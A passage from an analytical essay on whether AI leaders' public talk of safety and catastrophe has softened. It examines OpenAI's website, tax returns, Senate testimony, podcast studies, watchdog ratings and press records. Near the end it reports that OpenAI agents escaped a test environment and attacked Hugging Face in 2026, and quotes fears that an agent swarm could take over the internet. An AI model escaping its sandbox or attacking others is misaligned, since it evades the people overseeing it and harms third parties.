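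The drift in the meaning of "safe" is harder to spot because all its senses relate to harm. The count rose from 30 in 2018 to 121 in 2019, then fell to 27 in 2020. Much of the increase comes from one product, which OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) announced. It is a set of simulated rooms where a robot has to complete a task without bumping into clutter. The system records each collision. The developer decides in advance what level of collisions is acceptable, and the training method adjusts the penalty for them until the robot stays within that limit.

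The post contains "safe" or "safety" about 30 times, 11 of them in the product's name. OpenAI published a page for the accompanying paper, *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning* (2019), on the same day, which adds a few more. Without the announcement, the total for 2019 would be about 90, still three times the figure for 2018. So the launch explains roughly a third of the increase, and other work from that year must explain the rest.

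After 2019 the phrases around "safety" changed again. They included "safety bounty" and "safety incident" between 2020 and 2022, and "safety check" and "safety testing" by mid-2025. One phrase from 2023 and 2024, "safety security committee", is the name of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee without the "and", which the software removed. Every mention of the committee adds one to the count for "safe", even in a sentence that only lists its members.

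Researchers outside OpenAI have also changed what they study under the name of safety. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), an analysis of research papers on AI safety and ethics, the share of safety papers about understanding how models work fell from 56% in 2020 to 33% in 2025. Papers on attacking, defending or constraining models rose from 18% to 60%, while the most theoretical branch, agent foundations, fell from 18% to under 1%. The 2020 percentages may be unreliable because they are consistent with a sample of as few as 34 papers, but the change is large. Counts of the word "safety" in 2020 and 2025 would therefore measure interest in rather different things.

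### One paragraph a year

A document of fixed length and purpose avoids the problem of growing output. OpenAI's nonprofit has to describe its mission in an annual tax return. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) compares the wording across nine returns. Every version from 2016 to 2023 includes "safe" or "safely". The version for 2024 says only that the mission is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

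A chart would therefore show safety language disappearing from the mission statement in the same year that it peaked on the website. That contradiction is partly a dating error. OpenAI's *Form 990* (2024), the return for 2023, was signed in November 2024 and still contains "safely". The return for 2024, which omits the word, became public in November 2025. The word was removed at some point between those two dates, so a chart that used the tax year would place the change too early.

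People also disagree about what the deletion means. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University who first noticed it, said OpenAI was putting profit ahead of the safety of its products. OpenAI said "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal", and Gioino notes that its website still mentions safety when discussing the mission. Ebrahim's more modest point seems stronger. Removing a commitment from the mission statement makes it harder to hold the board to that commitment, whatever anyone at the company believes.

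### The public website and the research papers

Wilfley and colleagues found an ethics word in 3.8% of the web articles (16 of 424) and 17.2% of the publications (31 of 180). They attribute the gap to audience, saying that academic readers expect some discussion of ethics, while articles for the general public use the word "safety" instead.

The difference in length could produce the same gap, though audience may well matter too. The figures are shares of documents that contain an ethics word at least once, and a longer document has more chances to contain one. If ethics words were equally common everywhere, and a stretch of text as long as a typical web article had a 3.8% chance of including one, a publication five times as long would include at least one 17.6% of the time (1 − 0.962⁵), slightly more than the researchers found. Research papers are often more than five times as long as blog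 posts. The paper doesn't give mentions per 1,000 words, which would settle the question.

Of the 30 publications that use ethics words, 24 use them three times or fewer, sometimes only because the research used a dataset called ETHICS. Two of the three publications with the most mentions had outside co-authors, which fits the researchers' suggestion that academic partners encourage OpenAI to discuss ethics explicitly. Thirteen of the 30 had outside co-authors, but the paper doesn't say how many of the other 150 did, so we can't tell whether collaboration makes a difference.

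Counting articles by the tags OpenAI gives them on its website produces a different trend from counting words. The number of News articles tagged "Safety" rose from 2 in 2022 to 13 in 2023, then fell to 10 in 2024, while mentions of "safe" rose by 79% between 2023 and 2024. Tags are also a poor guide to vocabulary, since only seven of 52 Research articles tagged "Ethics & Safety" use an ethics word in the text.

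OpenAI can also change a tag long after publication. Using Internet Archive copies, Wilfley and colleagues found that "Planning for AGI and beyond", a post from February 2023, originally had the tag "Safety & Alignment" but now has only "Safety". A researcher who collected tags in 2025 would assign the newer label to 2023 and miss that OpenAI had once presented the post as being about alignment. The same problem could affect the text, because a live website shows only the pages the company has kept, in their current form. Wilfley and colleagues checked some archived pages, but they describe their corpus as a snapshot, not a complete record.

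### Seventy-five documents up close

Word counts show how often a company uses a word, but not how the company uses it. For *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) instead closely read 75 documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They searched each company's website for seven words, including "safety", "harm" and "trust", and worked from the top 25 results. About half the documents were blog-style updates, and most of the others were opinion pieces. To develop the codebook, two of the researchers coded small batches independently and revised the rules together. One of them then coded everything. The paper gives no figure for intercoder reliability.

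They found that "safety" is used for very different things. It includes a promise to business customers not to train models on their data by default in one OpenAI document, and preventing terrorists from using AI to build biological weapons in an Anthropic document. Google illustrates the problem of badly chosen goals with a robot barista that throws the cup when told to deliver coffee as fast as possible. A keyword count treats all of these alike, though the passage on biological weapons is plainly about catastrophe and the data promise is closer to customer service.

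De and colleagues also found that the companies repeatedly describe safety as a duty they share with users and governments, and as a process that nobody can finish before a product's release. The companies are much vaguer about who should answer for harm after it happens. They welcome regulation but want it light, and Anthropic calls the right kind "surgical". The researchers read this as a way of claiming authority while limiting outside control. A more charitable reader could say that some harms really are impossible to foresee, and the study does not test which reading is correct.

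None of this shows how the language changed over time. The researchers finished collecting the 75 documents in July 2025 and used pages that a search engine ranked highly, which may favour recent and popular ones. Sorting the documents by date would mostly show which old pages still ranked well. The researchers say that studies over time are still needed.

### The company and its chief executive

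De and colleagues left out texts by individual authors because one person's views may differ from the company's. For the same reason, these counts are limited evidence of Altman's own views.

The Safety Gym post, for example, lists Joshua Achiam, Alex Ray and Dario Amodei as its authors. Amodei was then at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, a rival company that he heads. The post contains about a quarter of OpenAI's "safe" mentions for 2019, so if that year's increase reflects concern about safety, some of that concern is Amodei's rather than Altman's.

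Companies also publish more for reasons unrelated to anyone's opinions. OpenAI publishes a transparency report because European law requires one, and a new safety team will write about its work whether or not the chief executive thinks about it much. Altman does approve budgets and hire senior staff, so a lasting increase in safety publications is some evidence of what he is willing to fund, but much weaker evidence of how dangerous he thinks AI is.

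Altman did put his name to some company documents. He wrote "Planning for AGI and beyond" and signed the tax return for 2023. The post is reasonable evidence of what he wanted to say in public. His signature on the tax return shows that he vouched for the filing, but it is little evidence of whether he chose the word "safely" or noticed it.

OpenAI's website and Altman's personal writing diverged in 2024. Mentions of "safe" on the website reached their highest point that year, and in September Altman published "The Intelligence Age", the most enthusiastic of the 14 texts in Pérez-Urbina's study. The essay appeared on Altman's personal website, so it was not in the OpenAI corpus. Many OpenAI posts list their authors, as the Safety Gym announcement does, so a researcher could count Altman's signed posts separately. Wilfley and colleagues recorded authorship for the documents they audited by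 hand, but their annual counts combine all authors.

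## What do leaders say when questioned in Congress and on podcasts?

Leaders choose their own subjects in essays and company posts, but somebody else usually chooses them in a hearing or an interview, so what a leader says there depends partly on the questions. Two studies have analysed this kind of speech at length, one using Senate hearings and the other a podcast, but neither separates volunteered remarks from answers to questions. The distinction matters for Altman's best-known warning to Congress, which he gave only after a senator and another witness had pressed him.

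### Six Senate hearings

Rachel Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analysed the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held in 2023 and 2024. The hearings covered subjects ranging from rules for AI to journalism and election deepfakes, and 21 witnesses testified over 15 hours. Leach listed the witnesses by the interests they represented, then grouped statements into themes. Each statement was one to six lines of transcript, and most were about three.

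She found three ideas that industry witnesses kept expressing and that senators shared. The first was that AI will bring enormous benefits. Altman hoped for tools that would help cure cancer, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, estimated the cash value of human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more. The second was that nobody can stop AI. Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, told the senators that the genie is already out of the bottle. The third was that American companies must stay ahead of China and that light regulation is the American way to do it.

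Leach argues that senators adopted these ideas from the industry and often dropped the qualifications. Altman said that OpenAI's systems could not yet cure cancer. At the next hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

The order of the remarks doesn't always fit this account. Leach quotes Senator Dick Durbin's praise of AI's potential as an example of a senator accepting the industry's view, but Durbin gave it in an opening statement at the first hearing, before any witness had spoken. Blumenthal also mentioned cures for cancer that morning before Altman did. Senator Cory Booker used the genie metaphor at the first hearing, before Dally used it at the third. The senators may well have picked up these ideas from the industry in private meetings or from the press, but the hearings alone can't show that they did.

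Leach illustrates each theme with "representative examples" but gives no frequencies, so readers can't tell how often witnesses promised cures or whether they did so more often in 2024 than in 2023. Counting the statements would only partly solve this problem, because what witnesses say also depends on the hearing's topic, and a hearing about local newspapers offers few occasions to discuss human extinction.

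The study also includes very little testimony from AI leaders. Of the 21 witnesses, only Altman and Amodei run companies that build the most capable models. Leach quotes Altman several times but never quotes Amodei. Altman testified at only one of the six hearings, so all her quotations from AI leaders come from a single day in May 2023.

None of Leach's three themes is catastrophe, but witnesses may still have mentioned it often. She was looking for shared beliefs that serve the industry's interests, and she discusses Altman's fear of serious harm under the theme of inevitability. That theme also depends on inference. Altman never said that AI was inevitable, but Leach infers that he assumed it because he described only two options, releasing AI gradually or building it in secret and then "dropping it on the world all at once". Another coder could reasonably have left that passage out, and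 Leach reports no second coder.

### Arguments on one podcast

Truong, Phanish Puranam and Özgecan Koçak worked on a much larger scale for *Why They Disagree*. The December 2025 version covers 463 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a show of long interviews, from 2018 to April 2025. The researchers wanted to find the points at which optimists and pessimists about AI part ways, so they coded whole arguments instead of words. Language models did most of the work, in five steps:

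1. GPT-4.1 divided each transcript into segments on a single topic.
2. Two other models, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, independently summarised the guest's views. GPT-4.1 compared their summaries and produced a final one.
3. The two models turned each summary into "reasoning chains", and GPT-4.1 again settled the result. A chain consists of a conclusion and its premises. Each premise is a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement. The models also supplied premises that the speaker had left unstated but that the argument needed.
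4. The models gave each conclusion a topic and labelled it optimistic, pessimistic or neutral.
5. Within each topic, the models compared optimistic chains with pessimistic ones and looked for the premise at the root of the disagreement.

This produced 1,719 chains about AI and 1,130 conclusions about its risks and effects.

A 2026 revision of the study illustrates the last step by comparing Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligent AI. The models found seven disagreements between the two men and checked whether each would disappear if they settled one of the others. Only three passed this test of independence: whether AI will improve gradually enough for safeguards to keep up, whether well-behaved AI systems could defeat rogue ones, and whether humanity would get a second chance after a serious failure.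 The other four followed from the disagreement about gradual improvement.

Truong and colleagues found that speakers on the podcast who disagreed about extinction mostly disagreed about how complex systems behave. Optimists expected AI to do what its designers intend, while pessimists expected it to develop behaviour that nobody planned. On jobs, speakers disagreed about whether earlier waves of automation are a good guide to this one. They rarely disagreed about values in either debate. If that is right, a leader could stop giving warnings because his forecast had changed, while still caring about human survival as much as before.

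The researchers' regression also implies that about 27% of a male academic's conclusions were pessimistic, compared with 20% of a male technology executive's. The gap falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and many of the executives don't run AI companies. Executives were no more likely than academics to be optimistic.

The study's only finding about change over time, reported in the 2026 revision, is that later episodes were slightly more likely to contain pessimistic conclusions. This conflicts with the common impression that alarm has faded. But the finding covers all the guests together, and Fridman chooses whom to invite, so a few more interviews with worried researchers could produce the same result without any executive changing his message.

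**Validation.** The three models' outputs agreed at least 75% of the time on every task. Two doctoral students also extracted their own chains from 30 of the summaries, then judged the models' chains for the same summaries. In the November 2025 output, 11 of 109 chains only partly satisfied at least one student. In the June 2026 output, after the researchers updated the models and prompts, both students accepted 196 of 200 chains without reservation.

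That is a good result for the third step, but the students started from summaries written by language models, so they could not notice if a summary had left out a warning or made a joke sound serious. The attitude labels also changed a lot between versions. The December regression implies that more than half of the conclusions by male academics and executives were neutral, while in the revision only 20% of all labels were. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the revision covers more episodes and labels a conclusion separately for each topic it touches. Still, the size of the difference suggests that the new set-up more readily labels views as something other than neutral.

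Truong and colleagues assume that speakers try to be coherent, but not that speakers are sincere, and they don't treat a chain as a full picture of how someone thinks. A leader who says safeguards will keep up, but privately doubts it, would get the same chain as one who believes it. The unstated premises are even further from the speaker's private thoughts, because a model inferred what the speaker would have to believe for the argument to be coherent.

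The researchers also told the models to leave out Fridman's side of the conversation, which makes sense for a study of guests' arguments. But a reader of the resulting chains can't tell whether a guest brought up extinction or Fridman asked about it.

### Altman before two Senate committees

Altman testified to a Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023 and to the Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025. Because the speaker and the type of event are the same, the two hearings are easier to compare than most pairs of texts by AI leaders. Tech Policy Press saw a "notable shift in posture" by Altman and others between the two hearings.

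The senators' aims had changed too. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the official record of the 2023 hearing, begins with Blumenthal announcing a series of hearings "intended to write the rules of AI". The Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025) describes a hearing on how removing regulatory barriers could speed up innovation and secure American dominance.

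| | May 2023 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Title | "Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence" | "Winning the AI Race: Strengthening U.S. Capabilities in Computing and Innovation" |
| Purpose | Write rules and hold the technology accountable | Remove regulatory barriers and secure US dominance |
| Altman's opening remarks | What OpenAI's tools do, how it tests them, why regulation is needed | ChatGPT's growth, data centres, energy, American leadership |
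| Licensing | Proposed it for models above a capability threshold | Said that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" |
| Catastrophe | "Significant harm to the world", but only when pressed | No warning in his remarks on ChatGPT, data centres and energy |
| Benefit | May one day help to cure cancer, but can't yet | Already makes people more productive, with abundance to come |

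**Benefit.** In 2023 Altman mostly described the largest benefits as still to come and admitted that the technology could not yet deliver them. At the later hearing, whose official record is the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), he described benefits that people were already getting. He said that more than 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that some scientists reported being two or three times as productive. He then predicted a decade of "abundant intelligence and abundant energy".

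Coders using a codebook would probably count more abundance language in 2025. Part of the increase is because Altman had far more results to report than in May 2023, when ChatGPT was six months old. That doesn't explain his prediction about energy, which was still a forecast in 2025, as the cure for cancer had been in 2023. The energy prediction also suited the hearing, which Fortune (2025) noted was a perfect opportunity for Altman to talk about the international expansion of OpenAI's data-centre project, which the company had announced the day before.

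The clearest change is on **licensing**. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing the most capable models. He repeated the idea in his spoken statement, before any senator had asked him a question. The policy commentator Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, pointed out how badly this fits with Altman's statement two years later that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". A licence to release a model is a form of such approval, so the two positions are hard to reconcile.

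Wildeford's main guess was that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood. That mood had changed since 2023, when Durbin marvelled that large companies were pleading with the Senate to regulate them. In 2025 the chairman, Senator Ted Cruz, opened by saying that many in the industry had "foolishly" supported such rules, and that even supposedly benign regulation could choke innovation. Axios (2025) also described a dramatic change of tone on Capitol Hill. Altman may have come to believe that licensing was a bad idea, but he had good reason to oppose it at the hearing either way.

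One exchange in 2025 gives some idea of how much Altman's answers depended on the question and how much on Altman himself. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025) records Senator Maria Cantwell asking all four witnesses whether the country needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to help develop standards, "just yes or no". Altman replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." The other three witnesses, Microsoft's president and the heads of the chipmaker AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave, said yes.

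All four heard the same question in the same room, so neither the question nor the setting can explain why Altman's answer was less enthusiastic. In his 2023 written testimony, he had praised NIST's work on managing AI risks. That doesn't quite contradict his later answer, because he could appreciate the agency's work and still think the industry would manage without it. Cantwell demanded a yes or no, which gave him little chance to explain.

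**Catastrophe.** The table's entries for Altman come from different parts of the hearings. The 2023 warning of disaster is an answer to a question, while the 2025 entry covers only part of an opening statement, so the table can't show whether he had stopped giving such warnings by 2025. The 2025 hearing fills about 80 pages before the written answers, most of them questions from senators. Showing that the warnings had stopped would require coding all of it, then checking how often senators asked about catastrophe in each year.

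Some of the language didn't change. In *Testimony of Sam Altman*, Altman (2025) says OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity", as he did in his 2023 written testimony.

### How Altman came to name his worst fear

The full exchange is in *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), a rush transcript of the 2023 hearing. In his opening statement, Altman said that AI creates "serious risks" and that the benefits of OpenAI's tools "vastly outweigh the risks". He did not mention extinction, loss of control or mass harm there. In his written testimony, he did not mention extinction either, but he did refer to testing models for capabilities that could seriously destabilise public safety and national security.

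Blumenthal raised the subject of extinction by reading out Altman's 2015 line about the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He then suggested a much milder interpretation: "You may have had in mind the effect on, on jobs." The effect on jobs was Blumenthal's own biggest nightmare, and he asked Altman what his was and whether he shared that concern.

Altman answered the question about jobs but not the one about his biggest nightmare. He expected AI to eliminate some jobs and create better ones, and he urged the senators to think of GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, as "a tool, not a creature". He did not point out that Blumenthal had misread the quotation from the 2015 post, which was about the survival of humanity.

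Another witness, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, then told the senators that he didn't think employment was Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never said what was. Altman named his worst fear only after Blumenthal invited him to respond. He said it was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and added that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong".

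We can illustrate the coding with Altman's first four turns to speak: his opening statement and his answers about scorecards for AI models, jobs, and his worst fear. Only the fourth contains catastrophe language, in a single vague passage. "Significant harm to the world" sounds like mass harm, but a strict coder might not count it because he doesn't name the harm.

Two weeks after the hearing, he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, so his reluctance to repeat the 2015 warning doesn't show that he had abandoned it. His Senate testimony was milder than the statement he endorsed that same month. The witnesses had sworn to tell the whole truth, but in practice an oath does little to stop a witness from answering only the easier part of a question.

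Later quotations of Altman's warning leave out what prompted it. Durbin repeated "things can go quite wrong" to Altman during the same hearing, and Wildeford quoted the full sentence in 2025 as an example of Altman's concerns. Leach also quotes Altman's worst fear without mentioning Blumenthal's question or Marcus's intervention. All three quote Altman accurately, but a reader would naturally assume that he had come to the Senate to give this warning. He had in fact come with a request for regulation, including licensing.

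### Separate codes for volunteered and prompted passages

The same hearing has smaller examples of questions shaping answers. Senator Josh Hawley asked whether people should worry about AI systems that could predict and influence voters, and Altman called this "one of my areas of greatest concern". Hawley then described AI that could capture people's attention better than social media does and asked, "Should we be concerned about that?" Altman answered, "Yes, we should be concerned about that." A word count would include three uses of "concern" or "concerned" from these two answers, all in reply to a senator who had just suggested the worry.

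A codebook can deal with this by recording who raised each subject. A passage is volunteered if the leader introduces the subject and prompted if someone else does. It also helps to mark answers that came only after a follow-up, such as Altman's about his worst fear, and questions that the leader didn't answer. Altman's licensing proposal is therefore volunteered, and his worst fear is prompted. His answer about jobs counts as a missed opportunity to discuss extinction, with a note that Blumenthal had suggested another subject.

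The two kinds of passage also need different denominators. Volunteered warnings can be divided by the number of words, because the leader could have given one at any point. Prompted warnings should be divided by the number of times someone asked. Suppose a leader volunteers one warning at every hearing and gives another whenever a senator asks about catastrophe. If senators ask ten times at a hearing in 2023 and twice at one in 2025, his total falls from 11 to 3 even though his behavior hasn't changed.

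Coders would need an accurate record of both the questions and the answers. Hendrix's rush transcript includes a note asking readers to check quotations against the video. It has Blumenthal speaking of "accountability, reliability" where the official record has "accountability or liability", a difference that would lead coders to put a legal demand in the wrong category. The official records also include written answers that Altman sent to senators after each hearing. These also respond to questions, but he had time to draft them and staff to help, so they belong in a separate group from his spoken answers.

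Volunteered passages are better evidence of what a leader wants to talk about, but they still depend on the audience. Altman knew the title of each hearing before he prepared his statement. If he left warnings out of his 2025 remarks because he thought the committee wouldn't welcome them, coding those remarks as volunteered would correctly show that his message had changed, but not that he had changed his mind about how dangerous AI was.

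## What do watchdog ratings and press records show, up to late 2026?

Watchdog groups and reporters follow AI leaders almost week by week, which no coded study does. Until the end of 2025, their records mostly described leaders who had grown more hopeful, or at least quieter about catastrophe. Then, on one day in September 2026, the leaders of four of the largest AI companies backed slower development. Because these records consist of selected quotations, they can show that any softening was uneven, but they can't measure how large it was.

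### How the Future of Life Institute rates talk of extreme risk

The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies in its *AI Safety Index*, which it updates about twice a year. One indicator covers how openly a company and its leaders discuss catastrophic harm. The *AI Safety Index* (July 2025) lists the frequency, specificity and prominence of such talk as the criteria. Blog posts, testimony and signed statements count as evidence, but technical papers and safety frameworks don't, because other indicators cover them.

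For each company, the institute collected quotations and summarized them in a sentence or two. The summaries rely on adverbs such as "regularly", "sometimes" and "rarely", but the institute did not count statements or say how many a leader must make in a year to move from "sometimes" to "regularly".

| Company | July 2025 | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Company and leaders "regularly" | Unchanged | Among the most consistent, with sharper warnings |
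| OpenAI | "Sometimes"; Altman "notably more optimistic" | "Sometimes"; Altman "slightly more optimistic" | Unchanged from November |
| Google DeepMind | Its leaders "regularly", Google's leaders not | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Meta | "Rarely" | "Rarely" | Historically muted, with increasing emphasis on catastrophe |
| xAI | Company silent, Musk has a record of raising concerns | Unchanged | Unchanged |

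A panel of outside experts then read the evidence, and each expert gave a company one letter grade for the whole area of information sharing. That area had ten indicators in 2026, including this one, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. Anthropic's grade for the area fell from A- in July 2025 to B+ a year later, although the institute thought Amodei's latest warning was the company's sharpest to date. The grades therefore don't show whether leaders' warnings are rising or falling.

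The Future of Life Institute's change in wording on Altman is also misleading, because it reflects no new statement from him. The wording went from "notably more optimistic" in July to "slightly more optimistic" in November, which could suggest that he had become gloomier in between. The second phrase comes from the institute's recap of its July findings, which lists nearly the same quotations. The November update adds a contrast between his "lights out for all of us" remark of January 2023 and the calmer forecasts in "The Gentle Singularity", but both are older than the July index.

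There is little evidence for either adverb. In July the institute compared five items from 2015 and 2023 with two from 2025, and included nothing from 2016 to 2022 or from 2024. One of the two 2025 items is Altman's remark to senators that requiring government approval would be "disastrous". That is an opinion about regulation, which someone who fears extinction could also hold.

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute warned that its research for the indicator had no formal structure and that media prominence had probably skewed the results. The definition in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) no longer includes that warning, though many of the quotations are the same. All three versions also date a Guardian interview with Hassabis to 2024, but it came out in October 2023. The one-year error hardly affects a general rating, but it could matter to anyone comparing 2023 with 2024.

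Meta's new description shows how a change of staff can alter a company's rating and make the company look more worried without anyone changing their mind. The institute removed a remark by Yann LeCun, who had called fears about extinction "complete B.S.", because he left Meta in November 2025. It added a warning about engineered bioweapons that Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, had co-written before he joined.

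The 2026 index probably understates how alarmed AI leaders were by then. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* reported from the World Economic Forum in Davos that AI leaders thought slowing down would probably be better for everyone. The institute mentions in its introduction that Hassabis would support a pause, citing the forum, but its Google DeepMind entry for this indicator omits this and quotes a 2025 podcast instead.

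The institute also campaigns on AI. It organised the pause letter of March 2023 and an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public supports it. The 2026 index records which companies' leaders signed that statement. The institute's aims may make it quick to notice when a leader stops warning about risk, or may lead it to give extra credit to one who sounds alarmed, so the direction of any bias is hard to guess. Having an outside panel of experts assign the grades gives some protection against bias, but the institute selected the evidence they used.

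### Lovely's collection of quotations

In late 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely published *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* in the newsletter Obsolete. The essay compiles executives' statements to test a popular theory that technology companies talk up the risk of extinction to advertise their products or delay regulation. Lovely reasoned that if the theory were true, the heads of the richest technology companies should talk about extinction the most. That group is wider than AI leaders, since it includes the heads of companies such as Amazon and the chipmaker Nvidia.

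He found that most of them played down the danger. Musk was the only current head of a Big Tech company who had explicitly called AI a threat to human existence. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving. When asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta chose "more hysterical". Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared the workings of an AI-driven robot to those of a microwave oven.

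Quotations can refute a claim about what technology bosses in general do, because a few clear counterexamples are enough. But the fuller record is more mixed. When a television interviewer asked Nadella in February 2023 about AI going wrong in a way that meant "lights out for humanity", he replied that runaway AI would be "a real problem". Lovely credits a reader with finding that exchange for the compilation, but his essay quotes only the unworried remark. Pichai told *60 Minutes* that the downside of AI was that humanity might lose control of it. The reporter's voice-over then said he meant control over disinformation and fake images. A coder would have to decide whether to go by Pichai's words or the reporter's interpretation.

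Lovely's second conclusion was that the founders of the leading AI companies had softened their language about risk as their companies grew. He blamed pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators, and above all fear of regulation, though he acknowledged that their views might really have changed. His main examples are Altman and Amodei.

Altman's remarks are weaker evidence of softening than they seem. In January 2023, when asked about the worst case, he said "lights out for all of us". That November he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct", which was about what he expected to happen. He could have believed both at the same time. Between the two interviews he also signed the statement on extinction, so even within 2023 his language didn't soften steadily.

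The evidence that Amodei retreated is stronger, at least up to the point where Lovely's quotations end. In October 2023 he put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe between 10% and 25%. In November 2024 he avoided giving a number and said of AI's economic benefits that "the last thing we wanna do is slow down". But the 2026 index reports that he has since put the chance at roughly 25%, the top of his old range. The two additional years of quotations make his retreat look temporary.

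### What is missing without a count

A dated quotation proves that a leader said something, and two quotations on the same specific question can prove that he reversed his position, as Amodei's remarks on slowing down do. But quotations can't show how often a leader warns people, because nobody has recorded the occasions when he didn't.

Suppose a leader gives 20 interviews in one year and mentions catastrophe in five of them. Ten years later he is famous, gives 200 interviews and mentions it in ten. Someone collecting his warnings would find twice as many in the later year, although the share of interviews containing one has fallen from 25% to 5%.

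A lack of warnings is just as hard to interpret. If a leader warns of catastrophe in a fifth of his appearances every year, and a collector picks two of them at random, there is a 64% chance (0.8 × 0.8) that neither contains a warning. So we should expect a couple of recent blog posts to contain no warnings even if nothing has changed.

Collections of quotations also tend to show leaders' language softening, even if it hasn't. People still repeat Altman's 2015 remark about the end of the world because it was so startling, but they have largely forgotten whatever dull things he told interviewers that year. Collectors can still find the dull parts of his recent speech. Comparing the most memorable lines of 2015 with ordinary lines from 2025 would make almost anyone seem calmer.

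### The warnings of 2026

In January 2026 Amodei published an essay arguing that public discussion had shifted from doom to opportunity, and that this was a mistake. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he thought "doomerism" had peaked in 2023 and 2024, yet the world was "considerably closer to real danger" in 2026 than in 2023.

The next push came that summer, when a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Semafor's *AI leaders back calls for US to pace tech development* (2026) reported in July that Altman called it "the first security incident that I have felt very viscerally". OpenAI and Anthropic backed a petition by 1,224 AI workers for regulation to "pace the frontier". Zuckerberg disagreed with the petition, which suggests that Lovely's finding about Big Tech has held up better than his finding about the founders.

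Berkowitz (2026) described the events of 12 September hour by hour in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. At 10 a.m. Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower development. An hour later Musk wrote, "Dario is right." At 12:30 Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and at 7 p.m. Hassabis wrote that the essay pointed "towards the right path forward".

Three of these four statements are short replies to the first, so together they are closer to one event than to four pieces of evidence. They also contain less catastrophe language than the headlines suggest. In the posts that Berkowitz quotes, Altman and Hassabis offered little beyond support for slower development, which is safety language rather than catastrophe language. Only Amodei described a disaster in any detail.

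Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that two things had changed his mind. AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a swarm of agents could behave. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He still thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He also said that pacing does not mean halting progress.

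Amodei opens the same essay by saying he expects AI to cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years and to bring "a world of abundance and empowerment". His warnings had become more urgent by November, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) he again began with medicine before turning to the risks.

Press accounts of the day left out some detail. Berkowitz reported that the takeover of the internet could come "as soon as six months from now", which is the near end of Amodei's range. He also wrote that Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, but Musk had signed the Future of Life Institute's pause letter in 2023. A researcher who relied on the article would overstate Musk's change of position.

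Growth alone doesn't make leaders stop warning about risk. By 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were far larger than when Lovely wrote, and both were preparing to sell shares to the public. Some of Anthropic's investors reportedly wanted Amodei to tone down his warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), so the pressure Lovely described was real. Amodei published his essay anyway, and Altman announced the same day that OpenAI would not go public that year.

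But the political incentives had also changed. Elections were 51 days away and members of Congress were demanding action, so promising restraint may have been the companies' best chance of avoiding harsher rules. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their words were a bid for favourable regulation or an election-season trick. Lovely's explanation could still hold in a weaker form, in which leaders respond to whatever pressure is strongest at the time.

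### Two interviews in one week

Nine days before Amodei's essay, Allen (2026) published an ominous interview with Altman, *Sam Altman's sobering siren*. Altman said that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody" and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters", according to The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of ‘sobering’ AI*. He expected progress on safety to set the pace from then on.

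Four days later the same reporter published a second interview with Altman, who said there had never been a better time to start a company. He said people with business ideas and no technical skills could now have "genius-level employees in every area of expertise", and called this "the revenge of the idea guys".

The Next Web interprets the two interviews as OpenAI managing two audiences. In its view, the warning makes the company look responsible, while the optimism answers a public that has turned against AI. That is plausible, but a simpler explanation is that one interview was about future models and the other about small businesses. The reporter and the outlet were the same, so neither can explain the difference, and Altman is unlikely to have changed his mind about AI over a weekend.

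A researcher would record September 2026 as a month of alarm if they coded only the first interview, or of abundance if they coded only the second. As with Altman's 2024 op-ed and essay, two texts can differ widely even when little has changed.

### Jobs went the other way

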